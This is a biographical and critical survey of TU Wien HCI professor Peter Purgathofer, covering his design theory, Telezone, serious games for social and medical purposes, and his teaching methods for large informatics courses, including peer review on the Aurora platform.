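# Peter Purgathofer: informatics professor for human-computer interaction at TU Wien

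## Studies, career and present post at TU Wien

Peter Purgathofer is an associate professor at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, where he belongs to the Faculty of Informatics' Human-Computer Interaction group. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computers. Most of his research concerns the place of design in software development, specifically how deciding what a program should be like for its users fits together with building it. He also works on informatics and society, which studies how computing and social life shape each other. His TU Wien profile, *Peter Purgathofer*, also lists digital games and e-voting (casting votes electronically, here mainly over the internet) among his research areas.

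Purgathofer calls himself an "experience designer". On his institute page, *peter purgathofer*, he says he means this in the sense of *Sketching User Experiences*, a book by the designer and HCI researcher Bill Buxton.

### Studies and academic titles

European Forum Alpbach, which organises a yearly conference in the Tyrol, gives the fullest dates for Purgathofer's career in its CV, *peter purgathofer*. He studied informatics at TU Wien from 1982 to 1991, then was a research assistant and doctoral student at the university's Institute of Design and Assessment of Technology until 1995. In 1992 and 1993 he was also a research assistant at Technische Universität Berlin. These dates overlap, so he may have held both posts at once or taken leave from the one in Vienna. He was an assistant professor at the Vienna institute from 1995 to 2005 and has been an associate professor since 2005.

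His early publications include work on hypertext, which is text that readers navigate by following links. According to the bibliography *peter purgathofer*, he and Margit Pohl wrote a 1994 paper on the problems of developing a tool for hypertext authors, and two more in 2000 on how such authors work. By then he was already running a design laboratory, and design methodology became the subject of his habilitation, the post-doctoral qualification that entitles an academic in Austria to teach a subject independently. His habilitation was in interactive systems, and he describes it as a discussion of the history, theory and practice of design methodology, with a focus on interactive software.

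Of the titles before Purgathofer's name, "Dipl.-Ing." is an Austrian engineering degree at master's level and "Dr. techn." is a doctorate in technical sciences. "Ao. Univ.-Prof." stands for *außerordentlicher Universitätsprofessor*, literally "extraordinary university professor", an old academic term for a professor without one of the ordinary chairs. TU Wien translates it as associate professor. Documents from different years show his progress to that rank. The credits of an art project from around 2000 list him as "Univ.Ass.", a university assistant. The title page of a dissertation by Konrad Baumann, which he supervised, lists him as "Ass.-Prof." By March 2008, when Ganglbauer (2008) thanked him in *Möglichkeiten des User Interface (Re)Designs in späten Projektphasen* for supervising her master's thesis, he was "ao. Univ. Prof." The Alpbach CV uses a single English term, assistant professor,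 for the whole decade before 2005.

Purgathofer writes that he has coordinated the bachelor and master programmes in media informatics since 2007, but European Forum Alpbach says he started in 2009. On his personal site, *peter purgathofer*, he says that he taught a seminar at the forum with the robotics researcher Minoru Asada in the summer of 2014 and joined its board of trustees in 2016.

### Design practice: the uid-lab and Telezone

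Between 1996 and 2004, for most of his time as an assistant professor, Purgathofer also ran the uid-lab, a design laboratory he founded. It worked with the firm gp design partners on Austrian and international projects. Its clients, according to Purgathofer, included the Ars Electronica Center, a museum of media art and technology in Linz; a Christian Doppler laboratory for software research; and the Sparkassen-Informatikzentrum, a computing centre of the German savings banks. The lab later became a separate design business and is now part of gp design partners.

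The best-documented piece of design from these years is Telezone, an installation at the Ars Electronica Center that let people on the web build small structures in Linz. Ars Electronica's *TeleZone* describes how visitors to the website drew structures with a simple computer-aided design tool. An industrial robot arm in the museum's lobby then built them by cementing one-centimetre rectangular elements onto a building area two metres across. The website showed the same structures in a three-dimensional model. Gravity and imprecision affected only the physical copy, and this contrast was part of the idea.

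The other part was social, as participants shared the building area and had to reach agreement about it. They began with a few rules, mostly basic physical conditions, and voted regularly on whether to change them. Several architects took part early by invitation. One of the invited groups, the studio LAb[au], says in *ars electronica 1999* that the project ran from 1999 to 2003. Ars Electronica announced on the museum's project page that scholars from several disciplines would study how the online community organised itself and how the architecture related to the network.

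Purgathofer worked on the interface, which translated visitors' intentions into instructions a robot could execute. Erich Berger directed the project, Volker Christian designed the software, and Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, advised on the concept. The credits also list Purgathofer as an academic adviser, alongside the communication researcher Gerit Götzenbrucker of the University of Vienna, who became one of his regular co-authors a decade later. A separate credits page from Ars Electronica lists him only under "Consulting", so the size of his contribution is hard to judge.

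In 2000 Telezone won an Award of Distinction in the internet category of the Prix Ars Electronica, a competition for digital art. The journalist John Markoff (2000) explained the jury's reasons in *Where have all the Artists Gone*. The jurors looked for "Web-ness", the quality of a project that would lose something in any other medium, and they judged Telezone to be "today's state of the art in virtual community". They saw it as a successor to *TeleGarden*, an earlier work by Goldberg and Joseph Santarromana. The competition received about 250 entries, down from about 500 before, and the jury attributed the drop to the attraction of commercial work during the internet boom. The novelist Neal Stephenson won the top prize, the Golden Nica, and Telezone shared the second rank with *Exquisite Corpse*, a collaborative storytelling site by Sharon Denning.

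### Informatics as a design discipline

Purgathofer set out the theory behind this kind of work in an essay, "Is informatics a design discipline?", published in the journal *Poiesis & Praxis* in December 2006, and answered yes. He had been working towards the essay for at least two years. TU Wien lists a 2004 contribution, "informatik ist eine gestaltungsdisziplin" (informatics is a design discipline), to a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for informatics, and a 2005 conference paper on the short history of design methods.

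Purgathofer argues against the belief that designing can follow a fixed sequence of operations. Early work in software engineering was based on that hope. Participants at a 1968 NATO conference in Garmisch, Bavaria, discussed what became known as the software crisis, in which computing firms too often failed to deliver working programs on time and within budget. They wanted to replace improvisation with techniques based on mathematics and science, and many later models of the software process go back to this programme. Purgathofer cites the conference report.

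His argument then turns to history from outside computing. Architects and industrial designers had tried to formalize their work some years earlier, in a movement that most accounts date from a 1962 conference in London. One of its central books was *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964) by the architect Christopher Alexander. A building has to satisfy many conflicting demands. Alexander proposed a mathematical way of sorting them into independent groups, so that a designer could deal with each group separately and then combine the results.

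Alexander himself gave this up. In the preface to the 1971 paperback, which *Notes on "Notes on the Synthesis of Form"* (2023) reprints, he wrote that the formal procedure had turned out to be unnecessary, because a designer could arrive at the same diagrams one at a time, from experience, by thinking about the forces at work and the conflicts between them. He also wrote, "I reject the whole idea of design methods as a subject of study", because he thought it was absurd to study designing apart from the practice of it.

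Purgathofer concludes from this history that such approaches failed. The English abstract of his essay states that both practitioners and theorists "abolished" them, while the German one uses the plainer *gescheitert* ("failed"). He then turns to later design theory on how designers think. Among the works he cites is Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), according to which skilled professionals learn what their problem is by making a move, looking at the result and adjusting. If that is right, better planning cannot make a fixed sequence work, because the designer does not yet know at the start everything the plan would have to contain.

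He therefore concludes that informatics should understand itself as a design discipline, because otherwise it will not deal properly with interaction design, the work of deciding how a digital product responds to its users. In his notes to the essay, he wrote that he wanted informatics to start a public debate about interactive products, similar to the way architects criticise buildings. He also complained that designers lacked good tools for sketching interaction, and he had begun a weblog with the Swedish researcher Jonas Löwgren to collect examples.

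The historical step in Purgathofer's argument is the weakest. Alexander found his own formal method unnecessary, but that does not show that no such method can work, and his complaint was about scholars who studied design without doing any. The movement nearly collapsed in the 1970s but recovered during the 1980s, well before Purgathofer wrote. The tradition of systematic design is also broader than the methods he dismisses. Herbert Simon argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that design could become a structured body of knowledge with its own established theories, and *How to Define Design in Industrial Control and Automation Software* (2025) applies this argument to engineering today. On this view, most engineering design consists of combining known elements in new ways to get a predictable result, and anyone can learn to do it. Mechanical engineers already use repeatable methods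 of this kind, but software engineers have not fully adopted them. Yet the paper also treats it as a misconception that design starts from well-defined requirements, and so agrees with Purgathofer on the point that matters most to him.

In German-speaking countries, many software projects begin with a *Pflichtenheft* (literally "book of duties"), which sets out what the finished system has to do. Disputes about requirements soon become disputes about this document. According to lecture notes from the University of Zurich, people use the word for several different documents. In *Anmerkungen zum Pflichtenheft*, Snelting, Giffhorn and Braun (2009) set out a typical student version for their course at Karlsruhe. It runs to about 20 pages and includes a full description of the task, the minimum requirements, optional extras, what the product will not do, the intended users and operating conditions,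 the necessary hardware and software, and a detailed list of functions.

In 2007 Purgathofer gave a talk in Berlin, "Pflichtenheft Considered Harmful", at the annual meeting of the informatics and society section of the German informatics society. The title echoes Edsger Dijkstra's 1968 letter against the "go to" statement, as does the title of Purgathofer's 2006 talk, "airbags considered harmful". TU Wien records only the title and occasion of the Berlin talk, so his reasons have to be inferred. The most likely reading follows from the essay of the year before. If designers find out what a product should be by designing it, a Pflichtenheft makes them settle the matter in advance, when they know least.

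There is still a good case for the *Pflichtenheft*. The Zurich notes describe requirements management as a way to reduce the risk of building software that customers find useless or dislike, which is close to Purgathofer's own worry. A specification also has uses that have little to do with design. Sarre (2015), in *Spezifikation von IT-Systemen*, a lecture at LMU Munich, says its purposes include planning, estimating costs, accepting the finished work, judging faults that appear afterwards, and separating what the client has ordered from what would cost extra. A client and a contractor in a dispute over money need a document to refer to, however the design came about. The argument of the 2006 essay counts against treating the *Pflichtenheft* as a finished design, but it hardly affects its use as a contract.

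The essay's conclusion is also narrower than its title. Purgathofer asks about informatics as a whole, but the problems he wants to solve are those of interaction design. Someone who writes compilers or databases might accept everything he says about users without changing how they work. Oberhammer (2007), a thesis written at TU Wien at about the same time, tries to close this gap by treating both the internal construction of software and its outward behaviour as "wicked problems", a term from planning theory for problems that nobody can state fully before trying to solve them. Oberhammer proposes sketching for the outward behaviour and, for the internal construction, iterative methods such as extreme programming, in which developers build a program in small steps and revise their plans as they go. Extreme programming also appears among Purgathofer's references. The spread of such methods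 makes the kind of project he argues against, which runs from complete specification to finished product, look less typical of software engineering than it did in 1968.

Two other Vienna theses concern the practice of interaction design. In the dissertation that Purgathofer supervised, Baumann argues that methods from science and engineering can hinder interaction design, and that teachers of the subject should look to design education instead. He starts from a 1990 manifesto by the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who wanted software designers to train more like architects; Purgathofer cites it too. Prost (2009), in *Interaktionsdesign für Business Process Modeling*, followed a commercial project, the Infinica Process Designer, and found that interaction designers had trouble getting software developers to accept their work. Purgathofer's own project list also includes a 2007–2008 project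 called Infinica, a form-management system with money from the company Qualysoft. One case cannot show how common the trouble was, but it suggests that the trouble came partly from standing and responsibility within the team, which a better theory of design would not change by itself.

### Present post

Purgathofer's group, numbered E193-05 at TU Wien, is a research unit of the Institute of Visual Computing and Human-Centered Technology in the Faculty of Informatics, according to TU Wien's *Forschungsbereich Human Computer Interaction*. His older CVs instead list the Institute of Design and Assessment of Technology, where he started in 1991.

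Paweł W. Woźniak heads the group. According to the group's TU Wien site, he came to Vienna after posts at Utrecht University and at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The group's members combine informatics and engineering with psychology and other social sciences, and work particularly on mobile, tangible and sensor-based technology. TU Wien's *Human Computer Interaction E193-05* describes the group's aim as the inclusion and participation of people in technology design.

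In July 2026 TU Wien listed Purgathofer as curriculum coordinator for the bachelor programme Media Informatics and Visual Computing and the master programme Media and Human-Centered Computing. It also listed him as a substitute member of the curriculum commission for informatics and a coordinator for data protection and privacy. His teaching in the academic year 2025–26 included an introductory course on ways of thinking in informatics, a seminar on scientific writing, courses on digital making and gameful design, and project work.

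He has also continued to work with firms and public bodies since he stopped running the uid-lab. The university's list includes a patient viewer for T-Systems in 2008; a study for the Austrian railways' infrastructure company of the risks when staff fall back on manual operation, from 2013 to 2015; and a redesign for the machine builder battenfeld-cincinnati between 2018 and 2020. His current project, on what young people in cities and suburbs need for active mobility, runs from 2024 to 2027 with funding from the Austrian Research Promotion Agency. In 2012 he also started a podcast of long conversations with experts and founded the Positive Impact Games Lab with Fares Kayali.

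## Games for social and medical purposes, and the teaching of game design

### The Positive Impact Games Lab

A positive impact game is designed to do some good beyond entertainment, for example in health or social integration. In *Du bist dran! Spielerisch die Welt verändern?* (2015), Schwarz, Götzenbrucker and Kayali credit the term to Jane McGonigal's book *Reality Is Broken* (2011). The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) defines these games as "serious games", or games with a purpose other than fun, that accompany social change. Purgathofer's group uses the term more broadly and includes games for health.

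Fares Kayali, who founded the lab with Purgathofer, had written his 2008 dissertation on music-based games under Purgathofer's supervision. From 2011 the two worked on YourTurn!, a game built around music videos. The lab followed a year later and probably grew out of that project. Purgathofer already had some experience with games, as TU Wien lists a project on the emotional design of dramatic computer games from 2005 to 2007. Health soon became a second main subject. A project on a gesture-controlled game for preventing and treating dementia ran from 2012 to 2015, and another used gameful design to support therapy in 2013 and 2014.

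### YourTurn!

YourTurn! was a Facebook game for teenagers in Vienna from migrant and non-migrant families. The researchers hoped that players who made something together anonymously would get past the prejudices that often shape a first meeting. Gerit Götzenbrucker, who had advised on Telezone, led the project at the University of Vienna. According to TU Wien, Purgathofer led its part of the project, Kayali was on the staff, and the Vienna studio Broken Rules developed the game. WWTF's *Diversity* gives a budget of €302,000 and an end date of June 2013, while TU Wien's project list gives an end date of 2014.

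The team first interviewed teenagers about their habits and then built the game on what they had in common: music, YouTube, Facebook and online games. Two or more players take turns choosing short clips from YouTube videos, each responding to the clip before. They do not have to be online at the same time. The mix is finished when the clips add up to one minute. The players see each other's avatars only after that, and can get in touch through the linked Facebook profiles. Other players rate the finished mixes or guess their themes in a quiz, and the makers earn points that take them to higher levels.

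Schwarz, Götzenbrucker and Kayali interviewed 51 working-class teenagers aged 14 to 18, whom they met in youth centres, two schools and apprenticeship training centres. About a third had a Turkish background, a third had other migrant backgrounds, mainly south-east European and North African, and a third had no migrant background. A year later, after a three-month playing period, the researchers interviewed 40 of them again. They could not reach the other 11, who had dropped out of their training or stopped going to their youth centre. Twenty-six of the 40 had played the game, and the other 14 served as a comparison group.

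The teenagers mostly liked the game. Thirty-five of the 40 made at least one positive comment, most often calling it "interesting" or "creative", with 17 mentions each. Some of this praise came from the comparison group, who had only seen a short presentation of the game at the start of the interview. Players made more than 1,000 videos during the period, but the game was open to everyone, so the total includes videos by people outside the study.

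The evidence that YourTurn! changed attitudes is much weaker. The 15 most active players had a more positive view of Vienna's diversity than the interviewees as a whole. However, the players were teenagers who had said they wanted to try the game, rather than a random selection. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge in a note that they cannot tell whether playing made people more open or open people played more. In both rounds of interviews, about two thirds of the whole sample called diversity purely an advantage. More teenagers with migrant backgrounds described themselves as both Austrian and something else in the second round, but the researchers suggest that this may be because they were a year older.

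The team also mapped each teenager's circle of friends in both rounds. Comparing these maps would be the most direct test of whether the game brought people together, but the 2015 article covers only part of the project and does not report the results. The article recommends the game mainly as a tool for youth workers. Katharina Gollonitsch, a youth worker who tried it, thought it could start conversations about misunderstandings online and how easily people can manipulate content.

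The interviews also led the researchers to question the project's starting point. They found that working-class teenagers led similar lives whatever their background, and suggested that class matters about as much as ethnicity in everyday life. If so, a game that connects teenagers across ethnic lines deals with only part of their exclusion. But the researchers had no middle-class group for comparison, and they say the idea needs closer study.

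### Games for controlling a prosthesis

A myoelectric prosthesis is an artificial limb that its wearer controls by contracting muscles. Electrodes on the skin pick up the muscles' electrical activity, and the device turns it into a movement, such as opening the hand. At least half of people with arm amputations report problems with the control or function of their prosthesis, according to *Game-Based Rehabilitation for Myoelectric Prosthesis Control* (Prahm, Vujaklija and colleagues, 2017). Learning to use one takes long, repetitive practice, and many patients lose interest without a therapist. The research team, which included Kayali and Purgathofer, wanted to know whether ordinary video games could make the practice more enjoyable and improve control.

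Eleven able-bodied people who had never used muscle signals to control anything took part. The researchers placed two electrodes on each person's weaker forearm, one over the muscles that bend the wrist and one over those that extend it. Muscle contractions replaced key presses in three free games. In *SuperTuxKart*, a racing game, players steered left and right with these muscles and used the other hand to accelerate and brake. In *Pospos*, they moved through a maze and tensed both muscles at once to switch between horizontal and vertical movement. In *StepMania 5*, a rhythm game, they made short, long and simultaneous contractions in time with music.

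The team tested the participants before the games, straight afterwards and two days later. In the precision test, participants had to bring each muscle to 30 set levels of activity, between 10 and 90 per cent of its maximum, and hold each level for 0.3 seconds. This test also showed whether they could keep the opposite muscle relaxed. In the endurance test, they used both muscles in turn to follow a wave on the screen until they got tired.

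Two days after playing, the participants did significantly better on precision (p = .001), separating the two muscles (p = .02) and endurance (p = .004), but separation did not improve for strong contractions. Precision was worse immediately after the games than before, which the researchers attribute to fading concentration. They attribute the later improvement to rest combined with the experience of the first session.

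Prahm and colleagues conclude that games can effectively train this kind of control, but their study had no control group. Everyone took the same tests three times, and the researchers think it reasonable to expect some improvement from the tests alone. The results therefore show that beginners improved over two days, but not how much the games contributed. No one in the study had an amputation or used a prosthesis. Based on other studies, the researchers expected patients to perform similarly, and they planned to test this.

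Other groups have used stronger designs. In *Learning an EMG Controlled Game* (2016), Van Dijk, van der Sluis and colleagues randomly assigned 28 able-bodied people to a muscle-controlled version of *Breakout* or an ordinary Mario game, then tested them on both the game and a prosthesis simulator. In *Serious Games Are Not Serious Enough for Myoelectric Prosthetics* (2021), Garske, Dyson and colleagues write that earlier studies indicate muscle training alone does not improve prosthesis control. They distinguish games that aim for engagement and muscle training from those that closely imitate what a prosthesis user has to do. The Vienna study is nearer to the first kind, although Prahm and colleagues argue that its varied contractions resemble real use. In *Assessing effectiveness of serious game training designed to assist in upper limb prosthesis rehabilitation* (2024), Maas, van der Sluis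 and Bongers compared the two kinds directly by randomly assigning 36 people to a game that matched the prosthesis task, a game that did not, or a control group.

### Lasting effects

A common objection to games of this sort is that researchers rarely show a lasting change in behaviour, and the group raises it in some of its own publications. Prahm and colleagues call their work a short-term proof of concept and say it still needs long-term evaluation. Schwarz, Götzenbrucker and Kayali note that few studies have examined games intended to bring about social change.

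Purgathofer and his colleagues have responded by treating long-term motivation as a design problem. TU Wien lists a 2015 talk on motivation strategies in health games and a 2018 paper, "Design considerations towards long-term engagement in games for health", which he wrote with Kayali, Naemi Luckner and two others. Motivation is a sensible place to start, because a training game cannot help a patient who has stopped playing it. But this answers only part of the objection, since people can play a game for months without behaving any differently outside it. Testing whether their behaviour changes would take a study that follows players and a comparison group for months.

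### Pupils as game designers

In the school project Sparkling Games, pupils designed the games themselves. TU Wien's *Sparkling Games* lists Kayali and Purgathofer as the team, and Götzenbrucker and Vera Schwarz as partners from the University of Vienna. Pupils were meant to learn about informatics and society by turning a topic such as privacy, copyright or surveillance into a game.

The project ran during the 2015–16 school year at a grammar school, a commercial school and a technical school in Vienna, with four teachers and 60 to 70 pupils. The pupils attended workshops, looked for things players could learn from existing games and recorded their findings in a shared database. They then designed their own games in small teams, tried out each other's work at a joint meeting and showed the results at Game City, a games fair in Vienna's town hall.

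The pupils produced 18 games, 11 of them board games and seven digital. Security was the most common theme, with eight games, followed by privacy with seven. Four games had no significant connection to informatics and society. Most of the board games were quizzes, races to a finish line, or both. Some teams built their topic into the story or gameplay, but others struggled to do more than put questions on cards. All the digital games came from the technical school, where the pupils had more time and some relevant training.

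In *Voxel generation*, Schwarz, Götzenbrucker and colleagues (2020) surveyed the pupils at the beginning and end of the year to see whether the project had changed their attitudes. Fifty-seven pupils answered the first survey and 47 the second. A control group from other classes of the same type and grade had 64 and then 56 respondents. The two groups generally showed no statistically significant differences.

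Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the control group may have become more aware too. The survey could have made pupils think about the subject, both groups had the same teachers, and the participants may have talked to their friends. This is possible, but the result is just as compatible with the project having had no effect on attitudes. The researchers left the control group out of their detailed analysis because its answers were so similar, which makes the changes they report hard to interpret. For instance, the share of participants who said they did not use the same password everywhere rose from 40 to 51 per cent, but the cause could have been the project, public debate or the pupils being a year older.

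The researchers still conclude that the project raised awareness, partly based on a discussion with the four teachers. The teachers had seen pupils gain only limited knowledge, but become more sensitive to issues such as data privacy and password security and clearly improve at game design. They also said that exam preparation left two of the three schools too little time for the work, and the researchers concluded that project weeks would suit schools better than sessions spread over a year. The evidence that pupils with almost no experience can design and finish games is stronger than the evidence that doing so changes what they think about technology.

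### The Gameful Design course

Purgathofer teaches game design in Gameful Design, an elective in the master programme Media and Human-Centered Computing. He and Luckner most recently taught it in the summer semester of 2026. *Teaching gameful design* (2019) explains the course's approach. It argues that guidelines alone cannot teach someone to design a serious game, so students need a method for engaging with a real problem, exploring ideas, and repeatedly trying out and reconsidering their designs. The method is based on research-based teaching, design thinking and explorative design, and it follows from Purgathofer's view that designers learn what a product should be by designing it.

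*TU Wien:Gameful Design VU (Luckner)*, a page on the student wiki VoWi, describes the course from the students' perspective. Students work in groups of two or three, which change from one session to the next, and have one to three weeks to build a prototype for each challenge. Most prototypes are not digital. Tasks in 2015 included a war-themed board game that players could not win by controlling territory, a serious game about surveillance, and a game for concert audiences. The groups document their process on a blog and test their games in class. There is no exam and the grading is lenient, but the workload is heavy even for a course worth six European credits, or about 150 hours. The page therefore advises students to build only the one idea they want to test.

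### Board games for first-year students

In the summer of 2023, the course's 32 students designed board games for a real client, "Ways of Thinking in Informatics", the compulsory first-year course that Purgathofer also teaches. They went through three rounds of prototyping, working first on the basic rules, then on what players should learn, and finally on testing and balance. They finished with seven prototypes. The teaching team had five of them professionally produced and added other board games and some digital ones.

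Nearly 700 first-year students used this collection the following winter. Each had to play at least two games for a total of two hours or more, either at one of four events or with borrowed copies, and then write about the experience. Of the 426 students who answered a question on game-based learning, 84 per cent agreed that it was useful in higher education, as did about 94 per cent of the 88 women and gender-diverse students in this group. Of the 197 who reported meeting new colleagues, 191 described the contact as positive. Some students complained that the games were superficial or the instructions confusing, and the team rewrote some of the rules during the semester.

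These figures show that the exercise was popular, but they do not measure learning. Students also had to give the feedback as part of their coursework, which may have made it more positive. However, other people did the grading, and the researchers analysed the answers without names.

In 2024, Zheng, Fischer and colleagues looked more closely at one of the games, The Policy Maker, in *Learning from Designing a Board Game for Policy Thinking in Computer Science*. Two or three investors compete for a monopoly in infrastructure, food, information technology or education. Another player, the policy maker, tries to prevent this while pursuing a secret goal. The policy maker can inspect the investors' cards, change taxes and hand out grants, but only in an order fixed by a timeline on the board, because real laws also take time to pass and take effect. An investor who collects more than 20 cards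 loses half of them to a wealth tax.

Zheng and colleagues compared 78 survey responses about The Policy Maker with 108 about other games on the same topic, including a version of Memory and three digital games. Players rated The Policy Maker more entertaining and interesting, and were more willing to recommend it. They mostly agreed that it had deepened their understanding of policy, but were less convinced that it had introduced them to new concepts. In written comments, some said they had gained respect for how hard a politician's job is, while others could not see what the game had to do with the topic. Students also differed on whether it was better to play before or after learning the basic concepts.

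The study has several weaknesses as an evaluation. Students chose which games to play, and they judged their own learning instead of taking a test. The researchers selected 303 comments, of which only 16 were about this game, and they warn that dissatisfied students may have written too little to be included. Zheng and Fischer had also designed the game, in a course taught by their co-authors, Luckner and Purgathofer. The paper is more useful as an account of how students can turn an abstract subject into game rules. Zheng continued this work in a 2025 thesis on non-digital games for learning, with Purgathofer and Luckner as advisers.

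## Teaching large informatics courses

Several of Purgathofer's courses have had 600 students or more. No lecturer can talk through ideas with that many students, comment on their drafts and watch them try out designs, as a teacher with 20 students can. Luckner, Purgathofer and Fitzpatrick (2018), in *Reflecting on Challenges of Conducting Design-Based Research in Large University Courses*, write that the Austrian university system gives them no say over class sizes. They cite research showing that students rate large classes lower and that teachers change large courses in ways that harm students. They were also unhappy with the established format, a semester of lectures followed by one test.

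Most of Purgathofer's solutions rely on the students, who can give each other much of the discussion and feedback that the staff have no time for.

### From slidecasting to Aurora

Purgathofer gave a talk on weblogs as a tool for university teaching in 2005. In 2007 he was using the phrase "Massive 'Multiplayer' E-Learning", after online games that thousands of people play together. In 2008 a City of Vienna fund for higher education paid for his project "SlideCasting 2.0", subtitled "Community of Learners". Slidecasting means putting lecture slides online and opening them to comment, so that students can discuss a point where it comes up. Students who wouldn't raise a hand in front of several hundred people may still type a question.

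Slidecasting also gave students a reason to have a laptop open during a lecture. Purgathofer called a 2009 talk on it "OMG laptops im hörsaal" (OMG laptops in the lecture hall). The next year he and Salter published a paper on whether students with laptops in large lectures were distracted, paying partial attention or using them productively.

The team tried wikis, blogs and Twitter for online discussion among hundreds of students. Naemi Luckner and colleagues report that off-topic conversations took over, good contributions disappeared among the many comments, and some students used their anonymity to be rude or to derail discussions on purpose. Purgathofer treated this as a design problem. He supervised Holzkorn's thesis (2011), *Discuss. New Designs for Asynchronous Online Discussion for E-Learning in Higher Education*, on discussions in which people do not have to be online at the same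 time. In 2014 he and Luckner published "Layout Considered Harmful", a paper on how the arrangement of information affects dialogue.

The team also decided to build its own platform so it could change whatever caused problems. By 2018 this work was in its twelfth year. The name Aurora appears in TU Wien's publication list from 2014, in the title of a paper on exploring social online learning tools through design.

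The platform had no funding, and students did much of the programming, often for a bachelor's or master's project. The quality of the code varied with the people who wrote it. The team twice rewrote the platform from scratch, first moving from Django, a Python framework, to Java, and two years later back to Django. New versions were usually ready just in time for the semester, which left little time for testing. In one of the worst failures, a developer left a network port open, which exposed all the previous work of every student in the course to copying.

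### From task to grade

*Ways of Thinking in Informatics* (Frauenberger and Purgathofer, 2019) describes how students work in this system in a first-year course that Purgathofer developed with the HCI researcher Christopher Frauenberger. For most chapters of the course, students choose between several assignments, each divided into a sequence of tasks. They might read a scientific article, interview someone, design an infographic or sketch a user interface. In the last task, they reflect on what they have learned. They work alone or in groups and hand in the result online.

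Each student then reviews other students' work anonymously, without knowing whose it is. In the first full run, in the winter of 2017, students' own assignments and the quality of the reviews they wrote together made up 65 per cent of the grade, and a group project the other 35 per cent.

In later semesters, up to 750 students each had to write three reviews after every assignment. If all 750 did so, one assignment produced 2,250 reviews. Luckner and colleagues had only about 12 tutors a semester, and each would have had to write nearly 190 comments per assignment to give as much feedback.

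### Problems with student peer review

Scientists use double-blind review to check and improve work. In *Exploring the use of peer review in large university courses*, Luckner and Purgathofer (2015) thought it sensible to try the same method to give students personal feedback. In *Enabling peer review in large University courses*, a dissertation covering six years of peer review in Aurora, Luckner (2020) found that the basic version did not work as well as the team had hoped. Students hesitated to criticise each other, disliked the extra work and did not fully trust their peers' opinions. Having to write reviews also often made them less motivated to continue with their own assignments.

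Their distrust is understandable, since a first-year student's reviewer usually knows no more about the subject than the student does. The stronger case for peer review is that it benefits the reviewer. Frauenberger and Purgathofer present it as practice in giving and accepting criticism, an aim of their course. Reviewers can benefit even if some reviews don't help the recipient, but a student with three poor reviews still lacks the feedback the system was meant to supply.

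Luckner summarized the difficulties as three problems: reviews varied in quality, the process had to feel fair, and students had to stay motivated in a course where they largely directed themselves. Her recommendations include guiding students through the semester, making the process transparent and not ranking students against each other.

The team also replaced three identical reviews with a guided review, an open review and a checkbox review, as Luckner and Purgathofer describe in *Insights from Peer Reviewing in Large University Courses* (2022). They surveyed students about the change, analysed the 101 responses qualitatively and used them to find possible improvements. In a semester with 750 students, 101 responses would be about 13 per cent, and students with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The survey covered students' experience and acceptance of the reviews, so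 it cannot show which type produces the best feedback.

Such effects are hard to measure in a running course. In one study, Luckner and colleagues saw the quality of reviews drop steeply halfway through and learned only by chance that many students had a big test in another course at the time. They also found that a change to the platform could help in one lecture course and make no difference in another that used it in the same semester. Because the courses and the platform kept changing, they could rarely compare one semester with the next.

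Control groups would help with this, but the team largely rejects them because students in a compulsory course need equal chances, and the researchers do not want to give some of them an older design when they believe a newer one is better. This objection is strong when one version is clearly worse, but weaker when nobody knows which is better, since the new design may then put students at a disadvantage. Every student writes all three types of review, so researchers could vary the order at random and compare the quality of the results without treating anyone unfairly.

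The team mostly relies on surveys, records of activity on the platform, meetings with tutors and informal "student café" sessions, where students can complain about the system or praise it. HCI researchers normally put great weight on what users want, but the team does not simply follow students' wishes, because students often want less coursework or an easier way to pass, while their teachers want them to learn more.

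### The flipped lecture

Purgathofer later changed the lecture as well. He and Kender presented "Flipping a 700 Student Classroom" at an education conference in 2021. In a flipped course, students study the material before class, which leaves class time for questions and discussion.

Flipping a course suits large classes in one respect, because recording an explanation takes the same effort for 700 students as for seven. It also frees class time for discussion, but 700 people still cannot all speak in a lecture hall. The method depends on students preparing by themselves, and Luckner had identified motivation in self-directed study as one of Aurora's main difficulties.

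### Ways of Thinking in Informatics

Purgathofer and Frauenberger spent a year developing "Ways of Thinking in Informatics", a compulsory first-year course that became part of all five of the faculty's bachelor programmes. Students of Gameful Design later made board games for the course.

The course exists because its creators think that many problems in informatics are now "wicked" in the sense of planning theory, and that most of its products affect how people live together. In 2017, Purgathofer and Frauenberger helped organise a workshop on values in computing that led to the Denver Manifesto. The course was their response to the manifesto, which asks universities to teach future researchers and practitioners to reflect on their moral positions as well as to write software.

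They also drew on "The Beauty and Joy of Computing", an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley, that teaches computational thinking, or solving problems in ways that computers make possible. They considered computational thinking only one part of the subject. Purgathofer is blunter in the abstract of a 2024 talk in Copenhagen, *Ways of Thinking in Informatics*, where he calls it an educational "buzzterm" and remarks that informatics seems happy to have found its "assumed 'core'" in it.

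The 2019 article lists ten ways of thinking, roughly in historical order:

- **Pre-scientific thinking** uses alchemy, with its secrecy, as a contrast to open scientific exchange. The lecturers also draw a parallel with patents and privately funded research today.
- **Scientific thinking** covers experiments, scientific revolutions and the different ideas of good research within HCI.
- **Mathematical thinking** deals with abstraction and proof, including what people lose when they turn a messy problem into a formula.
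- **Computational thinking** treats code as a way to express knowledge as well as to instruct a machine.
- **Design thinking** follows the view of design in Purgathofer's 2006 essay, which many students find hard to accept.
- **Lateral or creative thinking** includes a warning to engineers that judging too quickly whether an idea is feasible can kill it.
- **Critical thinking** starts with cognitive biases and logical fallacies and moves on to bias in algorithms.
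- **Economic thinking** was confined to start-ups and their culture in the first year.
- **Responsible thinking** introduces moral philosophy and research ethics.
- **Criminal thinking** asks students to look at technology as an attacker would, so that they understand why security also depends on people and circumstances.

All the chapters address the history of computing, computers and society, and gender and diversity. Each week the class also discusses "the best and worst of informatics", a selection of encouraging and alarming news.

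For computational thinking, the lecture includes live coding, in which students watch someone write a simulation of the Monty Hall problem. In this problem, a car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens one of the other two doors, always one without the car. The contestant may keep the first door or switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times out of three, though many people think it makes no difference.

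A program can play 10,000 rounds almost at once, and a contestant who always switches will win about 6,667 of them. The count is convincing but doesn't explain the result. Frauenberger and Purgathofer think reading the code matters more than running it. The program places the car at random and makes a random first choice, which is right in a third of the rounds. Switching loses those rounds. In the others, the host has to open the only other door without a car, so the car is behind the remaining door and switching wins.

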